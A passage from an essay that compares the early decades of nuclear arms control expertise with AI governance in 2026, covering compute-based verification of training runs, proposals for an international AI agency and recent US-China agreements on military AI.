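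|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for international control | 1944 | Never | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, 1946 | 1 |
| Deterrence theory | 1945 | 1946 | Bomber basing study, 1953 | 8 |
| Detecting tests in the air | 1947 | 1948 | Debris from the first Soviet bomb, 1949 | 4 |
| Detecting tests underground | 1958 | 1960 | Lower count of Soviet earthquakes, 1962 | 17 |
| Private talks with Soviet scientists | 1955 | 1957 | Proposal for sealed seismographs, 1962 | 17 |
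| Inspecting civilian nuclear plants | 1944 | 1960s | Model agreement for whole countries, 1971 | 26 |

Some of these dates are debatable. The interval in the last row would be nine years shorter if the IAEA's first inspection, in 1962, counted as useful, but that inspection covered only one very small reactor.

Most of these results seem slow if counted from 1945, but several came soon after the work first received serious funding. The Air Force detected the Soviet test about a year after its detection budget began. Vela Uniform's seismologists lowered the estimated number of earthquakes within about two years, and American negotiators then asked for fewer inspections. RAND took longer, but the Air Force didn't ask it about bomber bases until 1951, and RAND had an answer by 1953.

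The Air Force could practise on American explosions and needed nobody's permission to fly over the Pacific. Seismologists had to wait for more underground tests to learn from, and inspectors had to wait for governments to let them in. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. If they are right, training more inspectors by 1950 would not have produced the treaty any sooner.

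### What carried over from older fields

Nearly everyone who worked on nuclear arms control in the 1950s had trained in something else. The best evidence that an older field helped is that its people, instruments or organisations were also used in the nuclear work. A resemblance between two plans is weaker evidence, because different people can have the same idea.

Almost all prewar knowledge of nuclear physics and radiochemistry was applicable to arms control. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission by chemically separating barium from irradiated uranium, and chemists later used similar methods on debris from the first Soviet explosion to determine when it had occurred. During the war, American aircraft had already flown over Germany to look for a radioactive gas that reactors give off. But the physicists' knowledge of fission did little to help them predict what Stalin or Congress would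 do.

By 1945 seismologists had a magnitude scale, good tables of how long waves take to cross the Earth, and a method of reading the direction of a wave's first motion. In 1946 Beno Gutenberg, a seismologist in California, published a study of the waves from the first atomic test. But seismologists had little reason before then to tell small earthquakes from explosions, and in 1958 they still greatly overestimated the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union.

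Many of the experts came from wartime research. *The emergence of cooperation* lists the eighteen members of Eisenhower's first science advisory committee, at least eight of whom had worked in the Manhattan Project or at MIT's wartime radar laboratory. Adler says that experience in one of these laboratories long remained a useful qualification for advising the government. The analysts who had studied bombing brought to RAND their habit of counting aircraft, targets and losses, and Wohlstetter's team used essentially the same method to compare bomber bases.

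This experience could also mislead. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who had directed operational research for the British navy, published a book in 1948 that used the bombing of Germany to judge what atomic bombs could do. He estimated that matching the damage would take several hundred atomic bombs, so they would not win a war on their own. His argument was reasonable while the United States had about fifty bombs, but the hydrogen bomb soon made it obsolete. In 1951 twenty or more physicists from MIT joined Project Charles, a study that concluded the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start at once. Long-range missiles made much of that defence obsolete too.

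Game theory was still new in 1945. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* the year before, and its most complete results covered contests in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In arms control both players can lose, so Schelling had to rework the theory before it was much use to him. Adler writes that the economists tended to treat strategy in a formal, detached and almost apolitical way, and that this provoked some critics to portray them as lesser human beings.

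Brodie's first book, *Sea Power in the Machine Age* (1941), studied how inventions such as the steam engine, the torpedo and the submarine had changed naval warfare and politics. When he read about Hiroshima, he could ask the same question about the bomb, and he had an answer within months. But William Borden, a former bomber pilot, also published a book about the bomb in 1946 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Borden thought the bomb would reinforce the oldest principles of strategy. He expected nuclear powers to spare each other's cities and fight over military bases, and he thought one side could win.

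Adler remarks that Brodie was right for the wrong reasons, so Brodie's background may only partly explain why he was right. Borden had more influence at first. By 1949 he was running the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950), which oversaw the atomic programme for Congress, while Brodie was still teaching at Yale.

### Disarmament conferences, inspectors in Germany and control of aviation

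Governments gained some practice at limiting weapons between the wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the ratio of battleships among five navies. The signatories kept their fleets and mostly wanted to avoid a costly arms race, so this was arms control, though it was not called that. The treaty had no inspectors, and it lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan withdrew.

Allied officers also inspected Germany from 1920 to 1927 to enforce the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles. They supervised the destruction of large amounts of equipment, but German officials hid some of the rest, and the army moved its forbidden aircraft and tank training to the Soviet Union. The IAEA's inspectors met similar obstruction in Iraq in 1991. There is little sign that the agency learned much from the German case, since its methods came from the nuclear industry and for its first thirty years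 it inspected governments that had agreed to inspection.

The clearest personal link between the interwar conferences and arms control theory is Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who had worked at the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932. In the 1950s he wrote a long book in favour of general disarmament, with Hedley Bull as his research assistant. Bull disagreed with him, and Bull's own book, published in 1961, is partly a reply to the older disarmament tradition.

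Aviation provided a closer model for the plans of 1946. In *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi argues that the aeroplane laid the foundation for internationalists' response to the atomic bomb. People in the 1920s and 1930s feared that bombers could destroy cities almost without warning, and airliners were not hard to turn into bombers. One answer was to put aviation under international control, which *World police for world peace* (2009) describes as a third way between disarming and matching a rival's air force. Under the boldest proposals, states would keep only light aircraft and hand their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, which would run its own airline and air force (Zaidi 2021).

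The obvious resemblance to Lilienthal's plan, with reactors and enrichment plants in place of airliners, is weak evidence of influence, because his board could have worked out its list of dangerous and safe activities from the physics alone. The organisations that promoted atomic control are better evidence. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* finds that in Britain the New Commonwealth Society and the United Nations Association did more to spread proposals for it than the scientists' associations that historians usually credit. Both belonged to an internationalist movement that had spent years on plans for collective security. An international air force even got into the 1944 draft for the United Nations and then into Article 45 of its Charter, though nobody ever formed one.

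This inheritance may not have helped. In February 1963 Lilienthal told an audience at Princeton that he and his colleagues had followed "a myth". He said the bomb was so new and so powerful that they had felt bound to look for an equally sweeping answer, a "Grand Solution". Zaidi thinks Lilienthal made the earlier proposals sound more uniform than they were. But he may have been right that the proposals encouraged people to treat the atom as one problem with one answer. The naval treaties offered a more modest precedent, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 looks much more like them than like the plan of 1946.

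The expertise that carried over from before 1945 was nearly all general skill, such as separating isotopes, reading seismograms or working out the cost of a bombing campaign. Hardly anyone had prepared specifically for governing nuclear weapons. Szilard had thought about secrecy since 1935. Inside the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, the preparation consisted of Bohr's appeals, some memoranda by Bush and Conant, and a few committee reports, all by people with other jobs. Outside the project, secrecy kept nearly everyone from knowing there was anything to prepare for.

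### The hydrogen bomb decision

The American government faced its next major choice in the autumn of 1949, before RAND had studied deterrence in any depth. After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission reviewed its whole programme. In a memorandum printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners asked whether the country should develop a "Super" bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. They had already put the question to their General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired.

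Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Their report gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It explained that once the fusion fuel ignited, designers could make the bomb as large as they liked by adding deuterium, which was cheap. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever make one. Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi condemned it just as strongly, but wanted the United States to renounce it and invite other countries to make the same pledge.

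Fermi and Rabi had good technical reasons for their proposal. The committee had found that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Fermi and Rabi added that other countries could very probably detect such a test with existing instruments, even without an inspection agreement. The Air Force's filters had caught debris from the Soviet atomic test less than two months earlier. A state would therefore struggle to get a reliable hydrogen bomb without others noticing. A test ban relies on the same reasoning, which Fermi and Rabi set out years before the Geneva experts met.

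The strategic part of the advice was much less developed. The majority argued in one sentence that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the American "large stock of atomic bombs" would be about as effective for retaliation as a Super. The United States had 170 warheads at the end of that year. Two years later, RAND began studying whether enough of them would survive a first strike. The committee also wrote that the Soviet Union was by no means certain to produce the weapon within a decade. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

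The committee met again in December, and no member wanted to change his view. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for a few minutes and asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb. They said it could, and he announced that work would go ahead. Bush tried once more in 1952, urging the government to postpone the first test and propose a ban on testing such weapons. The United States fired the device on 1 November, three days before a presidential election.

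Better expertise might not have changed the decision, since weapons scientists themselves disagreed about it. Herbert York, who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, judged in his 1975 Scientific American article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the committee's advice had been basically correct. On this view, the United States could have watched for a Soviet test and relied on its atomic bombs while it caught up. But Andrei Sakharov, who was working on the Soviet bomb by 1948, later said that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Edward Teller had already written to Fermi in October 1945 that if the weapon was possible, scientists could only delay it by some years.

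A mature field could have given Truman a detailed version of the Fermi-Rabi pledge and an estimate of how long he could safely wait. That might have led to the pledge being considered, or postponed the first test. It probably would not have stopped the research, because Truman based his decision mainly on what the Soviet Union could do, which he judged correctly.

The advice also harmed Oppenheimer considerably. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that at his security hearing in 1954, he first said the committee's opposition could not have been unqualified and permanent. After counsel read him the majority's words, he admitted that they opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort. The government withdrew his clearance that year, and other scientists could see that they too might suffer for giving unwelcome advice.

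### The growth of the arsenals

The committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb also wanted more atomic bombs. It told the Atomic Energy Commission that it was not satisfied with the scale of fissile material production and recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons, and both later expanded.

Official American totals appear in two Department of Energy publications, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) and, from 1962 onward, *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Soviet numbers are outside estimates, and the early ones below come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table reposted by the disarmament group CNDP. The world peak comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

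| Year | United States | Soviet Union | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1950 | 299 | About 5 | About 300 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | About 1,600 | About 20,300 |
| Peak | 31,255 (1967) | More than 40,000 (1980s) | About 70,300 (1986) |

The effect of the hydrogen bomb is even clearer in the arsenal's explosive power. Between 1953 and 1957, the number of American warheads rose less than fivefold, from 1,169 to 5,543, while their combined yield rose about 240-fold, from 73 million tons of TNT to 17.5 billion. The average yield per warhead rose from about 60 kilotons to about 3,200.

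In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) calls the numbers of weapons arbitrary, despite officials' claims that they were needed. He blames rivalry between the armed services, faith in technical superiority, and a "hyperactive definition of deterrence". Lieutenant General James Gavin told a congressional committee in 1956 and 1957 that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, 106,000 of them for the battlefield. General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Chester Barnard, the telephone executive from Lilienthal's board, had warned in 1950 that security through technical superiority was a deadly illusion.

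The American arsenal had reached about three-fifths of its peak by 1960, the year Schelling published *The Strategy of Conflict*. That timing suggests that the theorists came too late. An earlier theory of how many weapons were enough might have helped a president refuse the generals' requests. Eisenhower distrusted many of those requests but had few independent analysts to help him argue against them.

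The Soviet arsenal is a problem for this explanation. It grew more than twentyfold after 1960, through the ABM Treaty and the years when Soviet institutes were training their own arms control experts. Both countries had mature expertise by the 1970s, yet the Soviet arsenal kept growing while the American one was below its 1967 peak. Norris also complains that officials could stretch deterrence to justify almost any weapon, so an earlier theory might only have given Gavin better arguments.

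### What later governments reversed

Governments have since undone much of the growth. The world had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, some 83% below the peak. Kristensen and colleagues say most of the cuts came in the 1990s, although recent agreements often get the credit. The Department of Energy reports that the number of American short-range nuclear weapons has fallen by more than 90% since September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew most of them without waiting for a treaty. Experts had helped design the treaties and inspections of those years, but the end of the Cold War gave governments the reason to cut.

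The cuts themselves are partly reversible. The United States still stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads, and the number of warheads in the world's military stockpiles is rising again. The United States also withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

Other choices produced lock-in, meaning that later decisions could not reverse them, or could do so only with great difficulty. No government can take back the use of the bomb on two cities or the fallout from atmospheric tests. The hydrogen bomb is less locked in, since governments could in principle scrap every one, but the knowledge of how to build them would remain. Arms control expertise matured in the 1960s, so it could help reduce excess warheads, which were still there to cut thirty years later. It came too late to affect the bombings of 1945, and it could do little about the 1950 decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

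### Luck and the Cuban Missile Crisis

All of this assumes there was time to make corrections later, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 nearly ended that chance. American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and Kennedy ordered a naval blockade while his military chiefs pressed for an attack. The United States had about 25,500 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300, and only a few dozen Soviet long-range missiles could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

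By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the theory of deterrence was well developed, and some of the people who developed it had colleagues in the Pentagon. But the theory could not make up for what Kennedy's advisers did not know. Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that could have been used against an American invasion. On 27 October, Soviet forces shot down an American reconnaissance plane over the island. The same day, American sailors, unaware that a Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo for firing before other officers calmed him down.

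Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles, after Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. That was only his impression, but if he was anywhere near right, the peaceful outcome is poor evidence that the experts had arrived in time.

It is tempting to reason that expertise developed late, no nuclear war followed, and so late expertise was enough. A small calculation shows how little survival can prove. Take two theories of the Cold War, one in which late expertise kept the total chance of nuclear war down to 1% and one in which it left the chance at 50%. Somebody who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then learns that no war happened, should give the dangerous theory a probability of

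(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 34%.

Even a straightforward reading of the record therefore leaves the dangerous theory with a one in three chance of being true. But if a nuclear war would have left nobody to look back on the Cold War, everyone who does look back will find that humanity survived, whichever theory is true. Survival is then no evidence for either theory, and the chance stays at 50%. A war in 1962 would probably have left some survivors, at least in the southern hemisphere, so a fair estimate lies between one in three and 50%. The 1% and the 50% are invented, and they don't show whether experts deserve the credit if the safer theory is true, since fear could also have kept the risk down.

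During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. Schelling and others had suggested something similar before the crisis. The test ban followed in August. Experts had prepared both ideas, but governments adopted them only after being frightened by a crisis they could not have counted on surviving.

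Norris thinks we were lucky that the crisis did not come later, when both countries had mature nuclear forces and would have had them at high readiness. By then there were also many more arms control experts, better satellites and a direct line, but no later confrontation over missiles tested whether these would have been enough.

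## AI governance and verification expertise in late 2026

AI governance already employs hundreds of people, far more than nuclear arms control did in its first years.

### People, money and institutions

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated on the forum LessWrong that about 600 people worked in technical AI safety, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and about 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. His total three years earlier was about 400. He listed organisations and estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on the subject. His method easily misses civil servants and part-time academics, and it doesn't show how many of the 500 could help to design an inspection. Even so, the field looks large beside the American government's arms control staff of 1960, which Kennedy put at under a hundred.

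Companies are spending far more on AI than the United States spent on the atomic bomb. The Federation of American Scientists compares more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centres with the Manhattan Project's cost of less than $50 billion in today's money. Research on verifying an AI agreement has much less funding. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list funding among the subject's open problems and suggest that it could come from philanthropists, government AI safety institutes or DARPA, the American defence agency that ran Project Vela when it was called ARPA.

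When Vela began, Eisenhower's diplomats were already negotiating a test ban and needed its seismologists' research. AI verification researchers are still looking for someone to use their work. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want the government to speed up verification research. They looked for policies that would have little downside even if AI's dangers turn out to be small.

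AI governance institutions are further along than the nuclear ones were in 1946. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, by agreement with the companies. RAND employs three of the five people who wrote the 2025 verification paper. An international group of experts produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The test ban negotiators of 1958 had no shared body of evidence like this. At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead authors, compared it to the UN climate panel's reports and said that more than 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies back it.

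Theory is less developed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. Schelling wrote such scenarios for nuclear weapons in 1958. Liao thinks people should develop them for AI "before paying a terrible price".

### What an agreement might limit

An engineer can usually check an AI system by inspecting and testing it directly. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes this from the harder job of checking a system that another party runs, when the only evidence available is that party's signals that it is complying. An agreement between the United States and China would require the second kind of checking.

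The agreement might require developers to test each new model for whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to fix any serious problem before releasing the model widely. It might also require them to stop a training run once the model became too good at cyberattacks. Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation in advance and open it to monitoring. Both could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

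Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that expected its lead to last would have little reason to join, because giving warning would lose it part of the advantage.

Checking most of these rules works in much the same way. Inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a developer used before they can run the tests the agreement requires. Baker and colleagues caution that even if everybody obeys a limit on computation, somebody still has to show that the limit reduces the danger, a point arms control theorists would recognise.

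Some domestic rules already use computation as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A 2023 US executive order also required developers to report large training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures supplied by the companies. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check them.

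### Six ways of checking

The 2025 paper divides the problem into declared and undeclared computing, much as the IAEA came to do with nuclear material after Iraq. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that a model came from the training run described and that its test results are genuine. They must also look for undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres.

Checking a known data centre is a form of accounting. Suppose one has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them for 90 days at 40% of capacity. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

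100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

In an invented example, a data centre performs about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its owner declares what they were all for. If inspectors can estimate the total only to within 5%, they may miss about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a secret training run above the European threshold. In a data centre a tenth of the size, a 5% error would be too small to hide such a run. Inspectors of nuclear reprocessing plants have the same problem with plutonium, because the measurement error is larger in a bigger plant. Inspectors of data centres would therefore want other evidence as well.

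Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own if states built it fully, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Log what each chip does, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but none can yet withstand a determined state |
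| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could suit existing chips, but needs new devices and methods |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work adds up to the total, while trusted computers re-run part of it | Could suit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations privately | Ready to set up, with unclear effectiveness |
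| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Long established, but outsiders struggle to check the findings |

The last three layers are available now. The first three need much more research, and until that is done a state could probably evade them. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and it had not been formally peer reviewed. It concludes that all six layers are achievable because Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. That is encouraging, but the Geneva experts of 1958 also had a plausible network until Latter worked out how to muffle an explosion in a cavity. Baker and colleagues want companies and intelligence agencies to attack the proposals before anyone depends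 on them.

They also worry about the harm a successful system could do. Inspectors could steal models, and a device that can shut down a rival's chips would give its controller a great deal of power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a device.

### How ready the hardware is

Ansari's survey rates 20 hardware methods on a four-point scale, from usable now to speculative. It finds that the methods most useful for a treaty are the least developed.

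Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but they don't cover anyone who owns their own chips. Power consumption is also easy to measure, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. But power readings can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

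Software classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power and network traffic. Suppose a country has 1,000 large computing jobs, of which 20 are undeclared AI training, and the software is wrong about 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 other jobs, so fewer than three in ten flagged jobs would be undeclared training. Inspectors would then need to visit or question somebody to find out which.

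The 95% figure also comes from cooperative users. Nobody has systematically tested the software against people who disguise their training as something else. Seismologists had a similar advantage with the Rainier test because they knew when it had happened.

The most ambitious idea is to have the chip count its own operations. One design puts up to 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, and every block uses up an allowance that somebody must renew. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them together need fewer than

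10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million,

which is half a per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Another design encloses the chip with a separate processor that watches everything going in and out. A third adapts counters that the H100 already has. This would be the cheapest, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's own software.

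None of these has a working prototype fit for governance. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such a mechanism, and four more years to get it into enough chips. If they had started when the survey came out in April 2026, they would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. Advanced chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by then, which would make the mechanism harder to impose.

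Ansari relaxes one requirement for governance hardware, which need only reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does. Such a chip is much easier to build than a tamper-proof one.

### Baker's comparison with nuclear verification

Mauricio Baker, who led the 2025 paper, had earlier studied whether nuclear experience suggested that AI verification was feasible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the difficulties that nuclear negotiators had faced and considered whether each would be worse for AI. It focused on verifying training runs that use large numbers of specialised chips, with most of the checking built into the chips.

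One difficulty was secrecy. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all had agreed to disclose their civilian nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union had even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. A second was cost, but Baker's rough calculations suggested that inspecting large data centres would be no more expensive or disruptive than inspecting nuclear plants. A third was that AI had no inspection system to build on, but the strongest nuclear systems had all grown out of weaker ones. American and Soviet inspectors, for instance, checked intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones.

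Baker concluded that the problems would be manageable if people prepared by developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and by setting up a limited verification system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to.

Baker also reported that the strongest system of each nuclear type had no known major failure. This offers limited reassurance, because Baker knew of only a few serious attempts to cheat these systems, and successful cheating would not appear in the record.

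Later work has mostly confirmed that the first preparation is necessary, but suggests it will take longer. The 2025 paper no longer relies mainly on chips. It gives external devices and people as much weight, and notes that insecure chips may need replacing. Daley is more doubtful that technical progress will settle the argument about secrets. More thorough monitoring reveals more about how a company trains its models, and better analysis lets a rival infer still more from the same records. If the two governments share less, they leave more uncertainty, which domestic opponents can use to demand tighter checks. Baker thought privacy-preserving methods could largely deal with the secrecy problem, but if Daley is right, they may only shift it elsewhere.

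Nobody has made the second preparation. The closest is the European threshold, which gives regulators a legal reason to ask about large training runs. The IAEA was in roughly the same position before its first inspection in 1962, except that it already had the right to send inspectors.

### Nuclear specialists in AI governance

Most of the first arms controllers trained in other fields, and some of their successors are now moving from arms control into other fields. ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* featured two former American officials, Chris McGuire and Pranay Vaddi. McGuire was the State Department's leading expert on Russian nuclear weapons and arms control before he began to work on chips. Vaddi ran arms control policy at the National Security Council before moving to Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and MIT.

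Others are learning about AI in mid-career. Catherine Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes a week that nuclear policy specialists spent near San Francisco with people who build AI. The specialists were the first group in a programme run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit.

The need for people who understand both AI and nuclear policy was one of the main findings of a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026, which drew more than 60 people from the two fields. Participants said that officials often did not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while developers knew too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave in a crisis. Several called this a problem of translation. The meeting mostly discussed AI inside nuclear forces, where nuclear specialists' expertise is clearly relevant, but their authority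 on limiting AI in general is less certain.

Panda and McKeon advise AI researchers to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between nuclear and AI verification experts. The history of the test ban supports this advice, though governments took about twenty-five years to catch up with the seismologists.

In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals and students took part in a two-day research sprint organised by Uppsala University's centre for nuclear disarmament. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, one of the teams there, scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The criteria included the number of mechanisms, how much inspectors could see, and whether inspections happened automatically.

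| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I, on American and Soviet long-range weapons | 58.7 |
| New START, its last successor | 56.8 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 53.7 |
| 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran | 48.8 |
| Open Skies, on unarmed reconnaissance flights | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. For example, the convention against biological weapons has hardly any verification, although these weapons could kill enormous numbers of people. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, since the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other. This explanation fits the first three agreements better than the fourth, under which inspectors examined only Iran. The scores also depend on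 weights the team chose, so small differences mean little.

For AI, they expect governments to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events well before allowing deep access to models and training data. Baker's plan to begin with a limited system would fit that sequence.

Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has launched a project meant to help nuclear arms control as well as AI governance. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and that spring's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Governments seem more willing to talk about AI, so Perry World House will look for measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. It argues that rapid progress in AI matters less here than people think, because armed forces take years to absorb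 a new technology. That is fair for military use, but a company can release a new model to the public in a day.

### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

Several researchers have proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Ansari summarises a version by Haydn Belfield that combines four institutions. States would regulate domestic AI developers according to how much computing they use, and an International AI Agency would operate alongside a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its allies would also develop the most advanced AI in partnership with companies. Other researchers want a treaty with mutual verification, or a global "pause button" that relies on registers of chips and on limits enforced by the chips.

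Ansari objects that all of these depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard. The IAEA's history is a partial answer, because the agency also opened years before it could inspect anything. But it could borrow accounting methods from the nuclear industry and offer reactors and training in return for access. An AI agency would need something similar to offer.

Participants at the February meeting doubted that the IAEA model would fit AI at all, mainly because private companies lead its development and because its risks are less certain and more widely spread. The Federation of American Scientists recommends small steps instead, such as regular dialogues and a way to report incidents.

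### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have taken roughly those two steps. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither government has said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

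Two unofficial experts had published similar proposals days before, in September. Both took part in a private dialogue on AI and security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times reported their proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the term for different degrees of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems.

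Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already negotiating the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and nobody has shown that he took the idea from the dialogue. Cold War historians needed archives to settle similar questions of influence, and even with archives they settled only some.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*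 reports that he thought the agreement would not affect their countries' competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

This understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it goes beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any of the written statements released after the talks. The public therefore has only Bessent's account, and nobody has defined "major".

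Trump has spoken both for and against regulating AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroy trillions of dollars of value. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

| Measure | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi, 2024 |
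| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, September 2026 |
| Channel for serious incidents | Both governments, without a public list of incidents |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Trump and Xi, on Bessent's account |
| Ban on autonomous cyberattacks against nuclear command systems | Unofficial experts only |
| Declaration of large training runs | Researchers only |
| Inspection of data centres | Researchers only |
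| International agency with inspectors | Researchers only |

Verification researchers work mostly on the last three rows, and American and Chinese scholars now do some of this work together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discussed how to turn aims for AI governance into claims that can be checked through oversight, technical proofs or the computing infrastructure itself. They say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and companies. In 1962, a similar group's idea for sealed seismographs reached Khrushchev within months, but he already wanted a test ban. Neither Trump nor Xi has yet said that he wants a limit on training AI.

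## How AI differs from nuclear weapons as something to be governed

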